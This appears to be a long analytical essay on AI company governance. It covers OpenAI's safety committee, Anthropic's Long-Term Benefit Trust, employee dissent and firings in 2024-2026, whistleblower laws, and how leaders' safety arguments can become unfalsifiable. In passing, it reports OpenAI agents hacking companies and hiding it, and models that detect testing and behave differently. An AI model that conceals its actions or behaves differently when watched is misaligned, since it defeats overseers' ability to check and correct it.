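The Safety and Security Committee was a more useful change. When the board set it up in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he would help judge his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can delay a model's release until the company addresses its safety concerns. The old board's main means of control had been dismissing the CEO, which put the whole company at risk, whereas directors can now vote to hold back one model for three weeks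 without causing a major conflict.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let the revised plan go ahead in October on several conditions. The safety committee had to remain part of the nonprofit, with power to halt a release. Its chair could attend meetings of the company's board but could not be a member. On safety and security, the company's directors had to consider only the mission.

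These conditions make it easier for a worried director to mount a challenge. The director can now cite a commitment made to a public official, who can follow it up, instead of arguing from the word "benefits". The remaining weakness is that nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so in overruling the company they would mostly be overruling themselves.

OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission on its tax forms, which slightly weakens insiders' appeals to the mission because they can no longer quote that word. The effect is probably small now that the attorneys general have put safety duties in writing.

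### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they gave their own company a different kind of outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of shares that mainly lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic planned for the number of directors the Trust elects to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors, although the company chose the first group.

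Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who might. This puts them one step further from the company than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. The distance spares them from daily pressure, but they must judge the directors they choose from even less information than a board usually has.

The Trust's recorded uses of its power are appointments, including those of Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, and neither is known for work on AI safety. They could still challenge management, since confidence and a habit of speaking up may matter more than expertise if Westphal and Bednar are right about silent boards. But an appointment is weak evidence of independence when management is content with it. An appointment that Amodei had opposed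 would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Ordinary shareholders' votes don't determine the Trust's seats, so an investor who wants faster launches can't buy control of them. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, enough to decide most other matters. This protects the company from impatient outsiders, but directors who lose confidence in the founders can't rely on the other shareholders to outvote them. Under Anthropic's original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' votes count towards it, no such change could pass without some of those votes.

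### Amoral drift, and whether unusual structures can hold

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way a company can become less ethical than its owners want. Suppose a company gives up $100 million in profit to avoid polluting a river, and most of its shareholders approve. A bidder who intends to pollute offers them more than the market price. Each small shareholder reasons that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she may as well take the money. The bidder wins and pollutes the river, although the same shareholders would have voted to protect it.

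The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies limited the power of ordinary investors, which should stop investors from pushing the companies towards profit in the way Hart and Zingales describe. But the article warns that other people a company can't function without can still pull it towards profit. In November 2023, for example, no investor had a vote on OpenAI's board, yet within five days the staff, who could leave, and Microsoft, which could hire them, reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

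The argument is strong for OpenAI in 2023, but it attributes the result to governance structure alone, when the directors also made avoidable mistakes. They accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving examples, did not check their evidence, and acted a few weeks before many employees expected to sell shares. A board with the same powers might have kept its staff if it had published a documented complaint and named a successor willing to defend the decision.

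Others have reason to think unusual structures can last. In Denmark, charitable foundations have controlled large companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for generations. Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors left in October 2025 after a dispute with its controlling foundation, but the company did not collapse. That dispute was about commercial performance and how fast to renew the board, so staff and investors had less reason to revolt than they would if a foundation cancelled a profitable product.

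Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied Danish companies of this kind and found that they performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. The likely reason is that people who do not run a business can judge it more dispassionately. That reason should also apply to a safety mission, even though financial performance is the wrong measure for one. By that standard, Anthropic's trustees are better placed to make such judgments than OpenAI's overlapping boards.

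Anthropic's board has not tried to remove its chief executive, as OpenAI's board did unsuccessfully in 2023. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they would face a founder whose allies hold half the votes and a staff with valuable shares. They could hope that employees who joined because of safety would listen to a safety argument. OpenAI's directors assumed that their employees would not much mind Sam Altman's dismissal, and never showed them the evidence for it.

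## How employees at AI companies have dissented, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used the mission to attack a board that was trying to restrain their chief executive. Most dissent since then has targeted executives. In 2024 it came mainly from people leaving OpenAI, but by 2026 current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were criticizing their leaders under their own names.

### OpenAI in 2024

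In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which permanently barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back the shares. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and removed them that summer, saying they conflicted with its mission. Because of these terms, the silence of former employees before the changes is weak evidence that they were content.

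Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same week. He and Sutskever had led a team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He judged OpenAI against its mission, arguing that its responsibility to humanity required it to put safety first. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

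In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They wanted companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI replied that it agreed that debate was needed, and mentioned its new anonymous hotline.

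### The dispute over Greg Brockman's donations

Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group had announced that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

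Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. The employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer previewed a blog post for staff. In the published version, OpenAI wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement.

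Wolfe and his colleagues got a response to their objection, but they had little way of checking it and, like a director listening to a chief executive, had to take most of it on trust. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles think he picked one of its two leaders. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with Leading the Future, had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders, but Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

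By July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favours stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this, so the total is a poor measure of how many people felt strongly, although the other six were still willing to oppose their president on the public record. Cerón Uribe argued that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. Deng and colleagues, who studied breaches of ideological promises, expected employees in this position to serve the cause directly, and his donation comes close to that.

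By then Brockman had backed down. In a June Slack message that became public only in September, he told staff that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The message supports this, but Stan reports that the second $25 million had been due in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already late before the May meeting. Something else may have caused the delay, though staff pressure may then have turned it into a cancellation.

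OpenAI also changed its lobbying, dropping its support for the Illinois liability bill and backing a much stronger one. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers said they had helped push the company towards regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to several AI companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash. All of these would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so it's hard to say how much the employees achieved alone.

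### A petition that leaders also signed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into several companies and tried to hide what they had done. The worst case involved the software company Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, after that hack. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers from OpenAI.

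Anthropic's leaders also signed the petition, which makes it a mild form of dissent. Anthropic researchers who signed were agreeing with their company's leaders. OpenAI researchers who signed took more of a risk, but employees of competing companies signed the same text, so none of them had to accuse their own chief executive.

The petition is also compatible with the founding argument of both companies. A careful company that slows down alone gives up its influence, but if all the leading companies slow down together, none falls behind. Someone who fully accepted the case for racing could therefore sign. This is probably why so many people signed, and it limits what we can infer from the number of signatures about their willingness to defy a leader.

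Even so, after July, an OpenAI employee who worried about the pace of development could see from the list that at least several hundred colleagues did too. By contrast, the directors whom Westphal and Bednar surveyed underestimated how many colleagues shared their doubts.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. The headline on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), as *Fortune* published it, suggests that he spent three years at Anthropic, but the article itself says he spent three years doing research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) agrees with the article and adds that he worked at OpenAI first. Coxon therefore had less experience of Anthropic than the headline implies, but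 he could compare it with its main rival because he had worked at both.

Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. According to Stanciuc, he considered their safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Coxon was attacking the founding argument, whereas Leike had complained that OpenAI was neglecting a mission he shared. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

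Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to". The Associated Press counted two current employees who agreed with Coxon. Three weeks later, Curi mentioned several.

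Hubinger endorsed Coxon's claim that people at these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. At most companies, a senior manager who said this about the product would be contradicting the employer, but at Anthropic it is close to the official view and part of why the company exists. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger was bolder in admitting that there was no plan, because he was telling outsiders that even the careful people might not succeed.

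Anthropic's leaders appear to have let Coxon's colleagues speak very frankly about the danger without losing their jobs. Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Hubinger was still described as head of alignment science in late November. But Coxon, the one who rejected the reasoning for building the technology, made his case publicly only as he left.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

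On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later the three employees published a letter to the company's safety committees, and each gave an account of the dismissal.

Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI let the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examine internal records. The table combines the letter with their posts on X, as reported by NPR and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

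| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | Directors and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
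| Wang | Safety programmes | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

All three denied leaking information to *The Information*, which had published an article about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual.

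OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it has not published the specific violations. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that outside evaluators should keep their access.

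Both sides may be partly right. Korbak and his colleagues say that OpenAI was developing its policies during the investigation, so an employee could have broken a rule as written while doing what everyone around him did. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets or risking a lawsuit. A neutral investigator would check how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar information but had not been outspoken about safety. If it usually took no action against them, the official reason would look like a pretext.

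Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, took a position between the two. A Chinese report, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), quotes him as saying that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that only the kind of information involved could justify such a drastic step, and that OpenAI had not explained what kind it was.

Both sides cited safety to justify their actions. According to Curi, OpenAI said the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. The three wrote that the freedom to work with outside experts without fear is "an essential safety mechanism". They also said OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives and urged former colleagues to hold the company to it. They ended their letter by recalling that OpenAI is nothing without its people, a slogan staff had used in November 2023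 to demand Altman's return.

The firings could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who learn only that three safety researchers are gone, and not exactly what they did, can't tell what to avoid, so they may stay away from outside experts and awkward questions altogether. But the claim that the firings did discourage dissent comes mainly from the people who were fired, and the research leader's memo addresses OpenAI's motives, not the effect on staff.

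### Another resignation, and the worries of November

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public two days after the firings. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current rules for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

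Robinson held OpenAI to the rigour of a nuclear plant, so he relied more on the norms of other dangerous industries than on the company's mission. Sherron Watkins similarly judged Enron as an accountant. Robinson also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's culture was broken. He had helped write the specific commitments that an insider might cite, yet he concluded that the main problem was not a missing rule.

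In late November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report fears inside both companies about models they had not released. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarizes the report and describes a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to go. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models for now, while others were confident that people could keep control. One worry was that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, so a model may pass its safety tests and still be dangerous. The researchers accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety, again judging leaders by the company's stated purpose.

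Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. These employees spoke through a journalist, whereas in September Hubinger and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had raised concerns under their own names. If the October firings made people more cautious, one would expect more of them to turn to reporters. But employees might have avoided discussing unreleased models openly in any case, because such models are among a company's most closely guarded secrets.

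### Other reasons for speaking up

These employees may be so outspoken because of their bargaining power and a research culture that prized openness, rather than because of a safety mission. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who have extraordinary leverage because few people can do their work. In 2025, competition for them drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employers also give them favourable terms for earning their shares and let them post freely on X, where they celebrate their results, insult rivals and argue about the AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of that open research culture. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety to keep their best researchers.

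All of this makes it easier for employees to dissent. Leike found a new job at a rival within two weeks of resigning, and leaders who know that other researchers could do the same have a reason to listen to them, as Hirschman would have predicted. Moving to a rival is less useful to someone like Coxon, who thinks the whole industry is behaving recklessly.

Leverage better explains why researchers can risk objecting than what they object to. Someone who is hard to replace could ask for more money or more of the company's computing power, but some of these researchers asked instead for regulation that might make their own company stock less valuable. Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 to political groups and candidates, including supporters of stricter rules for companies like his own. High pay made these donations possible, but it doesn't explain why he chose to make them.

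Employees who are still waiting to receive most of their shares have a reason to stay quiet, while those who have sold enough to retire can speak freely. Online sceptics quoted by 爱范儿 suggested that anyone who quits an AI company over conscience should disclose how much stock they held and sold. This would help explain when people speak and show how much they gave up, although a rich person's warning may still be correct.

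Employees probably also have unequal leverage, because companies compete mainly for people who make models more capable. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety, and OpenAI was willing to lose all three in one week.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other AI companies compete for the same researchers, so comparing them partly tests these explanations. Meta made some of the largest offers in 2025. Some of its researchers may have signed the petition, but they have not been prominent in these disputes, which suggests that scarce skills and high pay are not enough to make employees outspoken about catastrophic risk.

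Meta has had dissenters, including Frances Haugen and Sarah Wynn-Williams, but neither of them was holding the company to a mission of making AI safe. Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to regulators and the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 to show that the company knew its social networks could harm people. Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, wrote a critical memoir. In 2025 Meta won an arbitration order that stopped her from promoting it, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

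Google DeepMind is closer to OpenAI and Anthropic in its stated mission, which is to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, but it belongs to a large advertising company with its own tradition of employee protest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts, arguing that such work went against their mission and Google's published AI principles. OpenAI's dissenters also appeal to their company's mission, but they object to the pace of development rather than to military work. Despite its history of protest, Google does not always tolerate dissent. In spring 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with Israel.

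xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, says it exists to understand the universe. When it released a powerful model in July 2025 without a safety report, the best-known criticism from AI researchers came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits Bergemann and Aven's finding that members of close-knit groups report outsiders more readily than insiders. xAI also seems to have been less relaxed about posting in public. Benjamin De Kraker said he left in February 2025 after the company told him to delete a post that ranked its next model below some of OpenAI's, or lose his job.

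Employees challenge their leaders at all of these companies, with or without a safety mission. The mission seems to affect what they dispute more clearly than how much they dissent. But the companies also attract different people, so it would be better to follow researchers who move between these companies and check whether they become more or less critical of their employer.

### What the law protects

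California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written partly to address the problem that the "Right to Warn" signers had described. It protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also protects these employees if they report a violation of SB 53.

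The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly requirement could reduce board deference, because directors would learn of some dangers without relying on the chief executive.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of US senators proposed in May 2025, would cover far more people, including contractors. It would also stop companies from using contracts to make employees waive their rights.

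| What happens | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety tester reports a specific catastrophic danger to a manager or a federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| An engineer without safety duties, or a contractor, makes the same report | Not protected | Protected |
| A safety tester tells an independent evaluator or a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |
| A researcher posts that the whole industry is moving too fast | Not protected | Not protected |

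Other laws fill some of the gaps. California already protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor. It also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which should protect the donations to Guardrails Alliance.

Much of the dissent of 2026 still falls outside these laws. Coxon's posts and Robinson's essay were addressed to the public. Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports, because METR is a private organization. If he or his colleagues had also reported a specific danger internally and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway.

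SB 53 does not protect outside directors either, because they are not employees. A director who lost her seat for demanding the results of a failed test would have no claim under SB 53.

Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such a statement might be more useful than either law to a researcher whose job includes talking to evaluators, because she would know in advance what she can tell them.

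## When a leader's safety argument can no longer be proved wrong

By late 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were objecting openly to their leaders' decisions. An objection can change a decision only if the leader's reasons for that decision could be proved wrong. When a chief executive argues that the company must stay ahead because its people are more careful than its competitors, directors and staff need to know what evidence would disprove the argument. If no evidence could, the leader can keep using it to justify decisions whatever happens.

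### What makes a license unfalsifiable

A leader holds an unfalsifiable license when they claim a moral right to make a decision and base that claim on a factual belief, such as that humanity is safer with this company in the lead. They must also be unwilling to accept any realistic event as a reason to doubt the belief and give up some authority. Because this last condition depends on what a leader would accept as evidence, two chief executives could give the same speech and only one of them hold such a license. Ordinary bad faith is different, because a leader who names a test, fails it and carries on has broken a promise that other people can see.

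The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible events. He contrasted physics with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought the theory's main weakness was that it fitted every case, which Adler's followers considered a strength.

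Popper also described theories that start out testable and later become untestable. He thought Marxism had made real predictions about revolutions, and that its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence when the predictions failed. This is the more likely danger at an AI company. Nobody can test whether the world would have been safer without Anthropic, but its leaders can make predictions that can be checked, for example that rivals will copy its safety practices. Their safety argument becomes unfalsifiable if they reinterpret every prediction that fails.

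People can also protect a belief through their actions. Chris Argyris, who studied how organizations fail to learn, called reasoning "self-sealing" when acting on an assumption prevents anyone from testing it. Suppose a chief executive believes that worried researchers can't be trusted with sensitive plans, and so tells them less. The researchers now know too little to judge the plans, so they start asking outsiders for advice. When the chief executive finds out, he or she feels vindicated. Argyris also noticed that managers often send contradictory messages, such as "Raise any concern you like, but the date is fixed," and then make the contradiction impossible to discuss.

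In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish between defending a belief from refutation with an added outside argument and defending it with something built into the belief itself. Psychoanalysis has a built-in defense if the analyst can explain a patient's disagreement as resistance. A safety mission has one if leaders can explain every critic as someone who doesn't understand the AI race. Boudry and Braeckman also describe moving targets, which are claims that people weaken under criticism and restore afterwards. A leader who says "our model is safe" might switch to "our model is safer than theirs" when a reporter asks about a failed test, then later return to the first claim. Leaders can use these defenses without being dishonest, because beliefs that have them tend to outlast beliefs that don't, and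 people can pick up the defense along with the belief.

### Why untestable beliefs appeal

Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested the appeal of unfalsifiable beliefs in four experiments, published in 2015 as *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*. In two, they varied whether participants thought evidence could ever settle a question. When participants thought it couldn't, religious people held their beliefs with more conviction, and a politician's supporters and opponents judged him more extremely.

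The other two experiments threatened people's views with facts. Religious participants who read an attack on religion gave more untestable reasons for their faith. In the last experiment, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings for or against their position. When the findings went against them, people on both sides became more likely to treat the issue as a matter of moral opinion instead of fact.

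This suggests that a director could watch for a chief executive who defends a launch with a prediction and then, after the prediction fails, defends it by talking about responsibility. That replaces a claim that can be tested with one that can't, at a time when the switch helps the chief executive. But the participants were defending their religion or politics in a single sitting. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on people defending an employer's mission, where colleagues can ask a month later what happened to the prediction.

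### Resignations and the rule of probability

Probability theory gives a more exact way to catch a belief that everything seems to confirm. Let H be the claim that "our leading the race is the safest course", and let E be the event that safety staff resign in alarm during the coming year. P(H) is how confident the chief executive is in H today, and P(H|E) is how confident he or she would be after E happened. These quantities have to satisfy an equation:

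P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Today's confidence must equal the average of the confidence the chief executive would have in each possible future, weighted by how likely each future is. Suppose the chief executive is 60% confident in H and thinks there is a 50% chance of alarmed resignations. He or she also says that resignations would strengthen the case, because only a company that hires people who care about danger would lose staff this way, and would raise the figure to 80%. Then:

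0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 + P(H|not E) × 0.5

The first product is 0.4, so the second must be 0.2, which makes P(H|not E) 0.4. If the year passes without an alarmed resignation, the chief executive's confidence must drop from 60% to 40%. A leader breaks the rule by saying in January that resignations would show how much the staff care, and in December that the lack of resignations shows how much they trust the company.

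The leader's numbers also imply a 67% chance that safety staff resign in alarm if leading the race really is the safest course, and only a 25% chance if it isn't. Most people would expect the opposite, since safety staff presumably have some ability to notice danger. The leader may have a reason to disagree, but needs to state it.

The rule allows several reasonable positions. A leader may think resignations are irrelevant to H, so that confidence stays at 60% whether or not people resign. Directors can then ask what would be relevant. A leader who is almost sure that people will resign can also become more confident when they do, but only slightly, and should lose much more confidence if nobody resigns. If the chance of resignations is 90% and they would raise confidence only from 60% to 62%, then a year without them would have to lower it to 42%.

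In practice, leaders rarely state any of these numbers, so nobody can catch their mistakes. They decide what the news means after they hear it. A director who wants to use the rule has to ask beforehand, "If three of our safety researchers quit this year, will you be more or less confident in the strategy?" The minutes then contain an answer that the board can use at its next meeting.

### Five questions about a promise to stop

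A leader can escape the charge of holding an unfalsifiable license by naming circumstances in which the company would stop, slow down or hand over the decision. Some promises of this kind are worth much more than others, and five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the leader name a stopping condition in advance?
2. Can an outsider observe whether it has been met?
3. Does someone other than the leader judge it?
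4. Did the company change it as it came near?
5. What happened when it was met?

A bad answer to one question may not matter much. For example, a company may have good reason to keep a test secret from the public, as long as an independent judge can see the result. But if only the leader can observe the condition, judge whether it has been met and rewrite it, a dissenting employee cannot hold the leader to the promise.

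### OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival

OpenAI's charter sets a condition in advance. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead. This is an unusual promise for a company, and it is close to an admission that OpenAI's leaders might not be the best people for the job.

An outsider would struggle to tell whether the condition has been met. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, people disagree about what would count as AGI, and "value-aligned" is a judgment of character. By contrast, insiders could check OpenAI's promise to give Jan Leike's team a fifth of its computing power, because it specified an amount. Tech Brew, summarizing the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

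OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safe enough to help, but it may have given someone else the power to block that help. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei's private notes show that the promise was his most important safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, and that as the deal closed he found Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival. Tech Brew was summarizing a magazine's reading of the notes, and Amodei left OpenAI unhappy the next year. If the account is accurate, employees who read the charter could not have known that the promise had become weaker, because its wording was unchanged even though it now depended on an investor with a strong interest in never keeping it. It would also show that having an outside judge is not enough, since Microsoft was outside OpenAI but had more to lose from a merger than almost anyone.

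OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the condition. The directors' brief merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 came closest to what the charter describes, but they arose from the crisis over Altman's dismissal, and nobody is known to have declared that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The condition has since become more relevant. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race, and OpenAI's leaders would find it hard to argue that a company founded by their own former safety researchers doesn't care about safety. They could still say that AGI isn't close, that Anthropic isn't careful enough, or that a merger would be illegal. Any of these claims might be true, but an employee could not use the charter to disprove them.

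### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a much more serious attempt at a testable promise. It tied safeguards to what models could do. If tests showed that a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger protections against theft and misuse before going further. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause. The company has revised the policy several times, and the most informative changes concern what would happen if a rival were less careful:

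| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | How a rival's conduct could change that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | When its models' abilities outran the required safeguards | It might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards imminent catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same basic rule, with revised thresholds | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
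| February 2026 | When it led the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant | It would not promise to pause alone while competitors moved ahead |

In 2023, only something like a rogue state could excuse Anthropic from its promise to stop, but by 2026 an ordinary competitor was enough. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. This is the company's founding argument, and it has replaced the stopping condition.

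Outsiders can read the policy and test results that Anthropic publishes, but the results often need interpreting. The company relied partly on a survey of a small group of its own staff to decide whether some recent models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and another executive decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, which gave directors a chance to object, although they would usually be considering a change the chief executive wanted, with evidence the chief executive's staff had prepared.

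The policy did have an effect when a condition came close to being met. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with weapons. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard for those protections to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. Anthropic may have been correcting an unrealistic rule, but the change would have been more convincing a year earlier, before anyone needed it.

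The February 2026 revision is similarly hard to judge. Anthropic said that tests had not given the clear answers it had hoped for, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company probably could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. All three reasons are plausible, and Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk in exchange, but the same reasons had also made the old promise difficult to keep. A researcher who joined in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause could reasonably feel that the company had broken its word, in the way Thompson and Bunderson describe, while a colleague who joined in March 2026 could not cite that promise.

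### Amodei's answer to Coxon

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said of Anthropic's leaders that "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they think they must build the technology themselves. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the resignation, points out that this is the company's founding argument, stated by someone who was leaving because of it. Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026).

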